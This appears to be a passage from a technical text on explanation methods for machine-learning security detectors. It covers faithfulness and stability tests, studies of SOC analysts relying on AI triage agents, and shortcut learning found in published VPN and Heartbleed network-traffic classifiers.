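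Integrated gradients reduce this problem by starting from a baseline input x′, often all zeros, and adding up the gradients along a straight line to the actual input:

r_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the two-feature example, this gives 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, the same as the Shapley values. The values match here because the formula is simple, but the two methods generally differ on real networks. The line also passes through inputs that cannot exist, such as an app with half an SMS permission.

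### Testing explanations on security systems

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explanation methods on four neural-network detectors rebuilt from earlier research. Drebin+ and Mimicus+ use named features, and Mimicus+ classifies PDF files by 135 properties such as the number of fonts. DAMD takes as input the raw instructions of an Android app, which can number more than 500,000. VulDeePecker searches for vulnerabilities in snippets of source code. The six methods were LIME, LEMNA, SHAP, gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance back from the output through each layer while keeping the total constant.

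The explanations varied greatly with the method used. On VulDeePecker, every method produced a different list of top ten features. One of the code snippets copies 100 characters into a buffer sized for 50. LIME highlighted memmove, the function that does the copying, and counted wmemset, which fills the source text beforehand, as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated gradients highlighted wmemset. A programmer may find LIME's explanation more natural, but that doesn't show which function the network relied on.

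Warnecke and colleagues therefore defined six criteria for judging explanations.

Descriptive accuracy is a test of faithfulness. It removes the k features that the explanation ranks highest and records the network's score for its original decision c:

DA_k = f_c(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)

If an explanation has found the features that the network used, removing them should make the score fall quickly. Integrated gradients did best on this test on average, and SHAP did worst. Because the test removes features, it favours explanations that measure the effect of removal.

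Sparsity matters because a person can inspect only a few features. Warnecke and colleagues scaled the relevance values to between −1 and 1, made a normalised histogram h of them, and measured how many lay close to zero:

MAZ(r) = ∫ h(x) dx, from −r to r

For one malicious Android app, LRP left 14 features with a relevance above 0.2, while LEMNA left 2,048.

Completeness means that a method can produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP are not complete because they work only when the detector classifies some altered copies of the input differently from the original. Removing features from an app that looks harmless rarely makes it look harmful. Only 31 percent of the benign apps in the Drebin+ data had at least 5 percent of their copies classified as malicious, a share that was sometimes enough for a meaningful explanation. For one benign app, SHAP returned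 only zeros. The same problem probably affects malware that the detector has missed, which is when an investigator most needs an explanation.

Stability means that repeated runs on the same input produce the same top features. The white-box methods are stable because they always perform the same calculation. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP did not reach an average overlap of 0.5 on any detector. On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared about two of their top 50 features, and two runs of SHAP usually shared none.

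Efficiency means that explanations arrive without delaying an expert's work. LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest app in the DAMD data.

An explanation method is robust if an attacker cannot alter the input so that the explanation no longer reflects the decision. None of the six methods met this criterion.

These are the averages across the four detectors:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Stability (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
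|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | No | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | No | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | No | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.05 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, which did well on everything except robustness. People without access to the network's weights, such as customers or outside auditors, cannot use either method directly. For them, Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME, or training a copy of the network on the detector's outputs and explaining the copy. The copies' top ten features overlapped with the originals' by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+.

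### When the explanation changes from run to run

The two-feature example shows how random copies can change an explanation. Suppose LIME's sample includes the original app but happens to miss one of the other three combinations. A linear model can match the remaining three outputs exactly, so the weights depend on which combination is missing:

| Missing combination | Weight of A | Weight of B |
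|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Feature A ranks as more important in one run and feature B in the other two, although the app and the detector have not changed. A slightly larger sample would include every combination of two features, but no practical sample could include every combination of 135. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 copies per explanation for LIME and LEMNA.

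The explanation is then irreproducible even if the detector always gives the same output for the same file. An analyst might write in an incident report that a file was blocked because of its JavaScript, and a colleague who explains the same decision again might get a list of reasons that does not include JavaScript. Saving the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, lets the colleague recreate the original list, but does not make that list more accurate than one from another seed. Using more copies reduces the variation but takes longer.

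Newer tests have found the same weakness. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, ran each method with two seeds on five security tasks and compared the top ten features. Integrated gradients and the other deterministic methods scored 1.0 every time. LEMNA has no results for two of the tasks because it does not support more than two classes.

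| Task | Number of features | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 135 | 0.116 | 0.170 | 0.381 |
| Phishing websites | 38 | 0.559 | 0.771 | 0.704 |
| Network intrusion | 39 | 0.419 | 0.532 | 0.740 |
| Windows malware | 100 | 0.192 | 0.229 | – |

(On the fifth task, sorting network attacks by type, LIME scored 0.560 and SHAP 0.586.)

Some of this overlap is due to chance, since two random lists of ten features would overlap by 0.074 on average if drawn from 135 features and by 0.26 if drawn from 38. LIME's 0.116 on PDF malware, which has 135 features, is therefore barely above chance. It is also much lower than the 0.446 that Warnecke and colleagues measured on Mimicus+, which has the same number of features, so a method's stability seems to depend a lot on how researchers set it up.

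A perfect stability score can also be misleading. A method that always returned the first ten features in alphabetical order would score 1.0 without explaining any of the detector's decisions. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in six of them LIME gave the same top features every time. But the altered copies of a network connection that ordinary LIME generates can break basic rules, such as when the average packet is longer than the longest packet. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed how LIME drew its copies and corrected those that broke the rules, the average overlap in the six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575. Because they made both changes at once, the drop could come from either.

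Some researchers use "stability" for other properties. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation survives tiny changes to network measurements that leave the decision and its confidence almost the same. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) looks for similar explanations across attacks of the same type. By that measure, SHAP was less stable than VoTE-XAI, which uses logic to find a minimal set of features. SHAP also sometimes missed features critical to the attack. An explanation could pass either test and still change between runs, or fail and stay the same.

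### When the model changes as well

Subasi and colleagues looked for inconsistencies that come from training. They used a ridge classifier (a linear model), a decision tree and a small neural network on two sets of network traffic. One contains 1.2 million connections from a 5G network, and the other about 674,000 connections, of which only 0.6 percent are harmless. They explained the models with SHAP, the linear model's weights, the tree's importance scores, and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the model's performance drops.

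On the 5G data, the two most important features for the linear model and the tree stayed the same across random seeds. On the other dataset, the top features changed with nearly everything that Subasi and colleagues varied:

- **The random seed.** Retraining with a different seed changed the top features of all three models.
- **Correlated features.** On this dataset, 30 of the 77 features were almost duplicates of another feature, with a correlation of at least 0.95. Removing them produced new lists of top features.
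- **The training settings.** For the neural network, it was enough to change the batch size (how many examples the training program processes at a time), the share of data held back for testing, or the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Changing all three at once left only one top feature in common with the list from changing the optimizer alone.

Different settings and optimizers changed the usual performance measures by at most 0.1 percent. Subasi and colleagues argue that this discredits the explanations, because the models perform equally well for apparently different reasons.

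This conclusion is only partly convincing. When Warnecke and colleagues repeated an explanation, the network stayed the same, so any change came from the method. Subasi and colleagues trained new models, and two models can reach the same accuracy using different features, so different explanations may both be accurate. The linear model's weights changed too, even though they describe that model faithfully. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to learn about attacks from an explanation, because the explanation may reflect an accident of one training run. Explanations, like Drebin's weights, also need to be checked again after each retraining.

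Subasi and colleagues also introduced "cross-explanations", in which they trained a new decision tree on only the top three features from one model or method. They counted the features as transferable if the new tree had a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.95. This measure accounts for both kinds of error and both kinds of correct decision, and a perfect score is 1. One of five feature sets passed on the 5G data, and four of eleven passed on the other dataset. The test is demanding because a feature can be important to a model without being one of three that are sufficient on their own.

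### Which method to believe

*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods on three tasks: finding anomalies in system logs, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting images altered to fool a classifier. The methods disagreed even about a single sequence of ten log events. Three gave the highest relevance to the first event, a routine message about receiving data, while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. DeepAID, which looks for the nearest normal sequence, pointed to an error message instead.

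For the PDF detector, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a white-box method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input) listed the same ten features. LIME shared only one feature with them and none with occlusion, which replaces features with a baseline value and measures the change in output.

Only LIME and plain gradients ranked the counts of JavaScript elements among their top ten features. In the earlier tests by Warnecke and colleagues, those counts dominated the explanations of Mimicus+, which also has 135 features. JavaScript appeared in 88 percent of the malicious files in that data and about 6 percent of the benign ones. The lists alone do not show whether the two networks learned different things or whether different settings produced different explanations of similar networks.

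Bhusal and colleagues also measured faithfulness as a correlation. One such measure, defined in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), replaces random groups of features with a baseline value and correlates the change in output with each group's total relevance. A good explanation gives high relevance to the groups that most affect the output. Bhusal and colleagues reported scores of 0.777 for integrated gradients, 0.676 for occlusion, 0.217 for LIME and 0.171 for SHAP, although occlusion's top features for PDF malware were among the least sensible. A malware expert they interviewed would have trusted only methods that ranked certain image features at the top. This tests whether an explanation agrees with the expert, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would fail if the detector had learned a shortcut.

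The ranking of methods also does not hold everywhere. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests on neural networks, SHAP had the highest average faithfulness score (0.63), followed by integrated gradients (0.57) and LIME (0.28). With versions designed to respect the rules of network traffic, SHAP scored 0.62, while integrated gradients fell to 0.43 and LIME to −0.07. LIME's score changed sign in five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

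El-Mahmoud and colleagues also prove that impossible inputs can affect explanations. Two detectors can agree on every connection that obeys the rules and differ only on connections that break them. A method that tests only valid connections must explain both detectors identically, but one that also tests invalid connections may explain them differently, even though nobody could tell the detectors apart in use. Nobody can repeat these experiments exactly yet, because the paper does not report the data splits, seeds, full lists of rules or explanation settings.

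### Does an explanation have to be complete?

The best argument for post-hoc explanations is that they can reveal problems without describing the whole model. Warnecke and colleagues report that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the decisions of all four of their detectors. Mimicus+ used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF. Drebin+ counted the combination of touchscreen use, internet permission and an entry in the app launcher as evidence that an app was harmless, although malicious apps often have all three. VulDeePecker used semicolons and brackets. The explanations also showed that some of the evidence was sensible. For the GoldDream malware family, DAMD relied on instructions from the function that intercepts text messages and calls.

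A developer can test suspicions like these by removing the feature, retraining the detector and measuring the result. Some claims about a single decision are easier to check. For example, a developer can run the detector once more to check whether its output would fall to 0.2 without the unknown host.

Rudin's objection still applies to what an explanation leaves out. If a shortcut is missing from the top ten, the network may not use it, or the method may have failed to find it. Bhusal and colleagues cite research in which some explanations barely changed after the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. Such explanations reveal little about what the network has learned.

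Subasi and colleagues conclude that explanations based on feature importance have no practical value for security experts. This seems too strong when applied to developers, who can use an explanation as a hypothesis to test. It is more persuasive for someone who has to decide about one alert without time for experiments.

Sometimes a readable model removes the need for post-hoc explanations. On the 5G data, the decision tree matched the neural network's accuracy of 99.96 percent. Bhusal and colleagues argue, however, that complex models often do better on raw data such as system logs.

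As a compromise, Shreekumar and colleagues built XSEC, a network that selects small groups of features and compares them with typical patterns it has learned for each class. It uses the same comparisons to make the decision and to explain it. Once trained, the network always gives the same explanation for the same input. XSEC was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on most tasks, but on phishing websites its false-alarm rate was 7.1 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the best ordinary network. XSEC still passes the selected features through a neural network that people cannot interpret.

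XSEC's explanations of network attacks highlighted the minimum "time to live", a counter that limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. Most harmless connections in the dataset had a value of 31, while attacks often had higher ones. Shreekumar and colleagues present this as a pattern an analyst can inspect, and they note that it is specific to the dataset. The value depends on the route and the computers' settings, so XSEC may have learned the test network's setup.

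## Security analysts who must act on explanations

The analysts who would inspect a pattern like XSEC's usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. When a detector raises an alert, a front-line analyst triages it by checking whether it is real and how urgent it is. The analyst can dismiss the alert, investigate further, or act at once, for example by cutting a machine off from the network. The analyst often has only minutes to decide because more alerts are waiting, most of them false.

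Dismissing a real attack gives the intruder more time, but isolating a healthy machine stops somebody's work. Practitioners disagree about which mistake to risk. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about using language models in security operations centres (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*). One analyst thought acting late was worse than locking an account by mistake, since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated responses too risky.

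### What practitioners want to know

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine-learning tools. Seven were managers and only two were analysts. The rest were engineers, researchers, developers and a penetration tester, who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation for a file that a model considers malicious:

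- **Highlighted features:** the file contacts servers that are known to control malware.
- **Prediction confidence:** the model is 90 percent confident.
- **Similar examples:** the file resembles three known malicious files.
- **Highlighted history:** the file appeared in earlier attacks.

Between 14 and 16 of the 18 practitioners expected each kind of explanation to be helpful. Ten wanted explanations to help them check whether the model was correct, for example by comparing its reasons with their own. Nine wanted to understand the security event itself. Nobody mentioned a confidence score as helpful for understanding the event.

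Existing explanation methods mostly help people check the model. An analyst responding to an attack also needs to know who is behind it, what might happen next and which addresses to block. One manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light" because it signals a problem without identifying the cause.

A faithful explanation may not supply the information an analyst needs. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. An explanation that listed the large transfer, the encryption and the late hour could have been completely accurate. But the analyst needed to know that a backup was scheduled then, and the model had no information about the schedule.

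Practitioners told Mink and colleagues that hand-written detection rules are usually easier to understand than machine learning, but not when the rules are complex or somebody else wrote them. One manager described staff searching for a rule's author to find out what an alert meant.

Some practitioners worried that explanations would create more work, since analysts already investigate alerts before acting. One engineer feared that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Still, when choosing a tool, practitioners were more willing to tolerate missed attacks than false alarms, partly because they could use several tools together.

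Thurner and colleagues found that this concern changes as SOCs hand more work to language models. Their participants worried more that people would rely too heavily on the model and miss attacks. The interviewers had asked directly about over-reliance, which may have made it more prominent in the answers. Both interview studies report what practitioners think, so they cannot show whether explanations improve practitioners' decisions.

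### Users, designers and adversaries

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 300 papers and classifies 75 of them. It distinguishes three groups of people who use explanations. Model users, such as analysts, want to understand an output and decide what to do. Model designers want to find faults in the model. Adversaries want to evade it, steal information from it or manipulate its explanations.

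These groups can get very different things from the same explanation. For example, a designer who sees the negative weight on an app-store address in the three-feature detector could look for a shortcut, and an attacker could add such an address to spyware. But an analyst would learn very little from that weight about what a flagged app does or whether to remove it from a phone.

Giving each group its own explanation is only a partial solution. Designers can keep their technical reports private, but Nadeem and colleagues point out that users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways. If the owner of a blocked app can learn from a message exactly what to change, so can an attacker. A company may therefore have to limit who sees the details.

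Of the 75 papers Nadeem and colleagues examined, 58 percent were about helping model users, but researchers carried out user studies in only 14 percent of cases. Some papers did not say who the explanation was for, or treated users and designers as the same people.

### Explanations that match an analyst's reasons

Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position: The Explainability Paradox*, set out several obstacles to using explanations in malware analysis. Both work at Leiden University.

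Researchers rarely measure whether an explanation matches the reasons a human analyst would give. The two also differ in format. An explanation method might give the SEND_SMS permission a relevance of 0.8 and a function that opens web connections 0.2, whereas analysts usually label a feature as either important or unimportant, so it is unclear which label a relevance of 0.6 should get.

Li and Gadyatskaya knew of no systematic user studies of explainable malware detectors. The only expert evaluation they found, by Bhusal and colleagues, involved a single expert. In *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM* (2024), six analysts worked with a language model's descriptions of malicious code. The study tested whether the descriptions helped analysts understand the malware, which is help that Mink's practitioners also wanted. It did not test explanations of a detector's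 decision.

The Leiden paper also argues that explanations are often too technical for ordinary users and too unstable for experts. Analysts sort malware into families by looking for similarities. If two samples from the same family get very different explanations, an analyst may not realise they are related. Li and Gadyatskaya cite tests in which several methods that explain a whole malware detector scored zero for stability.

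The argument for stability is convincing, but it is not always desirable for an explanation to match an analyst's reasons. If a detector relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation ought to look wrong to an analyst. Li and Gadyatskaya treat faithfulness as a separate requirement, and it seems more important than agreement with the analyst when someone is checking a decision.

### Persuading people and helping them notice errors

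People often follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may act on incorrect advice or overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

Li and Gadyatskaya cite an experiment on diabetes management in which explanations persuaded participants to follow advice even when it was wrong. The explanations did not improve participants' performance on the task.

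Greater agreement with a model is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps. A better measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Suppose people accept 70 percent of correct outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. If an explanation raises these rates to 90 and 50 percent, the gap stays the same, and the explanation has only made people more likely to agree. If it raises acceptance of correct outputs to 90 percent and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 10 percent, the gap grows to 80 points, and the explanation has helped people notice errors.

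### A trial with 167 analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that examines emails reported by employees as possible phishing, which means messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The trial took place at Microsoft, but the 167 participants were professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails under one of three conditions:

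- 52 analysts worked without the agent.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts, could read a short reason for each one, and knew roughly how often its verdicts were correct. The emails it considered malicious came first.
- 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI system had arranged them.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors. For example, Bono gave a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 a "harmless" verdict, with the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst judged one harmless email that the agent had supposedly flagged and one malicious email that it had supposedly cleared.

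Readers can calculate the gap from the published results for analysts with and without access to the verdicts. For those without access, "agreed" means that they reached the same conclusion on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Unaided | 82% | 48% | 34 points |
| Malicious | With the agent | 88% | 54% | 34 points |
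| Harmless | Unaided | 65% | 17% | 48 points |
| Harmless | With the agent | 86% | 46% | 40 points |

Analysts who used the agent were more likely to accept its "harmless" verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were correct. They missed 46 percent of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while unaided analysts missed 17 percent. These figures are fairly strong evidence of over-reliance, and they show no sign that the agent's verdicts and reasons helped analysts recognise its mistakes.

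Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without question, because the differences between the groups were small and not statistically significant. That may be true, but each analyst saw only one false alarm from the agent, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts, because no group saw verdicts without explanations. Analysts had to open a separate file to read the explanations, so some may have ignored them. Bono made sure that the false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, but real mistakes may come with explanations that are easier to question.

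Relying on the agent had benefits too. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious. Its agent catches 96 of these and wrongly flags 24 harmless emails, which is close to the accuracy that Microsoft measured on larger samples. If analysts behaved as they did in the trial, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Who decides | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails flagged |
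|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 21 | 311 |
| Analysts with the agent, checking every email | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts with the agent, checking only flagged emails | 36 | 13 |
| The agent alone | 24 | 24 |

If analysts checked every email, the agent would reduce their false alarms by more than half but barely change the number of missed attacks. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes a more ambitious goal, complementary team performance, in which people and AI do better together than either does alone. None of these arrangements clearly achieves it, because none beats the agent alone on both false alarms and missed attacks.

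Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts check only the flagged ones. Bono supports this arrangement because analysts usually agree with those classifications. In the example, however, checking the closed emails would catch another 13 attacks.

When the agent made no mistakes, analysts using it found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the unaided group. Bono attributes 83 percent of that gain to having fewer emails to check and only 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

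### Changing how explanations work

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a study with 24 participants, half of them security analysts and half graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
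|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

A counterfactual describes what would have changed the recommendation, for example if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. When participants could adjust the details of an alert and watch the result change, they made more correct decisions than with a confidence display or a written reason alone, though this took more effort. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

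These results suggest that the form of an explanation matters, but they do not show that an explanation is better than none, because participants always received some kind of explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also does not report separate results for alerts where the AI recommendation was wrong. The study's "trust calibration" score rose from 54.2 with the confidence display to 77.9 with the combined explanation. However, the score came from a questionnaire about trust, and people can trust a system more without getting better at judging when it is wrong. Rajhans advises caution because the study was small and used simulated tasks.

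Another option is to give evidence without recommending a decision. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that selects useful information about a network alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. In a study with 13 people who were not SOC analysts, it improved classification accuracy by 21.1 percent and reduced the time taken by 24 percent. Participants could not copy a wrong verdict because the assistant gave none, but misleading evidence could still have influenced them. The study does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because some of the benefit may have come from selecting the right information.

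Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) may explain the mixed results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. But Singh and colleagues warn that delaying recommendations may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

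How easily analysts can check an explanation also depends on the tools they already use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies poor integration with those tools as one of the main barriers to useful explanations, along with formats that don't correspond to security concepts. If an explanation names a suspicious server, an analyst can look it up in the SOC's records. If it gives SEND_SMS a relevance of 0.8, the analyst has no similarly quick way to check the number.

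## Network traffic classifiers whose results reproduce but mislead

Analysts judge one alert at a time, but a sensible explanation for one alert is little evidence that the detector works in general. Buyers and researchers usually judge that by test scores, and they trust a score more when another team has reproduced it. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) investigated how much confidence a reproduced score deserves. They reran published models of network traffic whose code and data were public, got results close to the published ones, and then examined how the models reached their decisions. Several models had learned peculiarities of their datasets that had little to do with attacks.

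Network traffic travels in packets. Each packet starts with headers, which hold addresses and delivery settings, followed by the content. The models in this section classify single packets or whole connections between two machines.

### Fitting a tree to the whole model

LIME and SHAP explain single decisions, as described earlier. Jacobs and colleagues wanted a picture of the whole model, so they built Trustee, which fits a surrogate model to it. The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a label. Trustee doesn't need the model's internal weights, only a dataset and a way to run the model on it. It works as follows:

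1. Run the model on every example in the dataset and record its answers. These replace the original labels, because the tree has to imitate the model, mistakes included.
2. Draw a random sample of the examples (Jacobs and colleagues suggest 30 percent) and set part of it aside for testing.
3. Fit a decision tree to the rest of the sample.
4. Compare the tree with the model on the part set aside. Add the examples on which they disagree to the dataset again, with the model's answers, so that later samples contain more of them.
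5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 50 times and keep the tree that best matches the model.
6. Prune this tree to its k largest branches, meaning those that classify the most examples. Ten is a reasonable start.
7. Repeat everything about ten times and keep the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues left that step out and ran Trustee 50 times on one detector, most of the resulting trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest only about 80 percent of the time.

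Fidelity measures how well the tree matches the model. For classifiers, Trustee calculates it as an F1 score, with the model's answers in place of the true labels. Suppose the model flags 100 connections and the tree flags 95, of which 90 are the same:

precision = 90 / 95 = 0.947

recall = 90 / 100 = 0.900

fidelity = 2 × 0.947 × 0.900 / (0.947 + 0.900) = 0.923

The fidelity would still be 0.923 if half of the model's flags were false alarms, because the calculation doesn't use the true labels.

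Fidelity is also weaker than faithfulness, because it compares only outputs. Suppose a model flags any connection that has at least two of the features A, B and C, and in the dataset the three always occur together. A tree that checks only A has a perfect fidelity of 1. But if an attacker removes A, the tree no longer flags the connection, while the model still flags it because of B and C. Nobody could discover this difference from the dataset, because it contains no connection with B and C but without A.

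### The VPN classifier

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts traffic and hides its destination by sending it through an intermediate machine. In 2017 Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish VPN traffic from other traffic, using the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. They reported precision and recall of at least 99.9 percent.

In slides for a talk also called *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2023) list an F1 score of 0.99 for the original network and about 0.96 for their reproduction.

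Trustee produced a tree with only three questions, each about a single byte, and its fidelity was 1. The main question is whether byte 49 is 17 or less. To find out what byte 49 meant, Jacobs and colleagues went back to the recordings. All the non-VPN recordings contained an Ethernet header, which holds the addresses that machines use on a local network, but about 90 percent of the VPN recordings did not. Without that header, everything behind it moves forward, so the same position holds different information:

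- In most VPN recordings, byte 49 is a protocol number, either 6 or 17.
- In the other recordings, byte 49 is part of the sending machine's hardware address and can have any value from 0 to 255.

A threshold of 17 therefore separates the two groups almost perfectly. Two of the non-VPN machines had 13 and 2 in that position, and the tree needs another split to classify such exceptions. The tree classifies traffic by how the recordings were saved, which is a shortcut in the sense used earlier.

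Jacobs and colleagues then altered bytes in the recordings to see whether the network depended on them too:

| Bytes altered | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

If the network had worked like the tree, altering bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN recordings would have made it misclassify all of them, but the change had no effect. The network could use other traces of the missing header instead. The slides point to byte 23, which records the type of capture file and is 1 with an Ethernet header and 101 without. As in the example with A, B and C, the tree had perfect fidelity on the dataset but wrongly predicted how the network would classify altered data.

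After Jacobs and colleagues altered the first 128 bytes, the network's average recall for the two classes was 0.555, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. So the network had learned almost nothing useful from the other 656 bytes. It may also have used information other than the file format, because the first 128 bytes include data that a sound classifier might use, such as packet lengths. Saving all the recordings in the same format and retraining the network would be a cleaner test.

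Rudin's warning that an imitation can match a model's outputs but work differently clearly applies here. The tree was still useful because it gave the researchers a reason to look at byte 49 in the recordings, where the missing headers are obvious.

### The Heartbleed detector

Heartbleed is an attack on a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A machine can check that a connection is alive by sending a short "heartbeat" message, which the receiver returns. The attacker overstates the message's length. If the attacker sends 16 kilobytes but claims to have sent 64, a vulnerable server returns the 16 along with 48 kilobytes from its own memory, which may include passwords.

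CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used public dataset, contains harmless traffic and 13 kinds of attack, including Heartbleed. It records 78 measurements for each connection, such as duration. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and reproduced the excellent published results. The model's F1 score on Heartbleed was 1.

This score deserved some suspicion from the start because the test set, a quarter of the dataset, contained only three Heartbleed examples. A detector that catches half of all Heartbleed attacks would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

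Before pruning, the tree that Trustee extracted had 899 nodes, too many to follow. Pruned to three branches, it identified Heartbleed by checking whether the server had sent back a packet larger than about 12 kilobytes. After removing this feature, Jacobs and colleagues found that the total time between the server's packets also separated Heartbleed from other traffic almost perfectly. This was because the attack program in the recordings had never closed its connection between heartbeat messages, so the connections stayed open unusually long.

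A large reply is at least part of how Heartbleed works, although servers also send large replies when someone downloads a file. The open connection is only an artifact of one attack program. To test whether the forest depended on the open connection, Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same program, but changed it to close the connection once the server had leaked data. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 score for Heartbleed fell from 1 to 0.

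The new attacks were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they differed systematically from the data used to train and test the model. They were still ordinary Heartbleed attacks, and a real attacker could easily close the connection too.

The pruned tree would probably have done better than the forest on the new attacks. Jacobs and colleagues kept the packet sizes the same, so these attacks should still have passed the tree's 12-kilobyte test. The forest evidently relied on timing as well, even though the tree matched its decisions with a fidelity of 0.99. Anyone who looked only at the tree's top split would have missed this weakness.

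### When removing a shortcut is not enough

nPrintML, by Holland and colleagues, treats each bit of the packet headers as a separate feature. On CIC-IDS-2017, Jacobs and colleagues reproduced an F1 score of 0.999 with 4,480 of these features.

The tree relied mainly on the time to live, the counter behind XSEC's explanations of network attacks. The sender's operating system sets its starting value, often 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each router lowers it by one. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter showed which side a packet had come from. It also singled out one kind of attack, because the dataset's creators had launched that attack from Windows and most of the others from Linux.

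Shortcuts rely on spurious correlations, which are statistical links between a feature and the label that come from how the data was collected. Jacobs and colleagues removed the time to live and other important features one after another, retraining the model each time. With only one optional part of the TCP header left, the F1 score was still 0.990. The data had so many features, and the attacks were produced in so few ways, that the model could always find another bit that happened to separate the groups.

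To test the model on real traffic, the researchers recorded about 12 hours of it on the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). They labelled the traffic with Suricata, a detection system that uses hand-written rules, and selected roughly equal numbers of harmless connections, port scans (searches for open services) and denial-of-service attempts. The model's average F1 score was 0.282. Suricata's labels may contain errors, but these are unlikely to explain why the model recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

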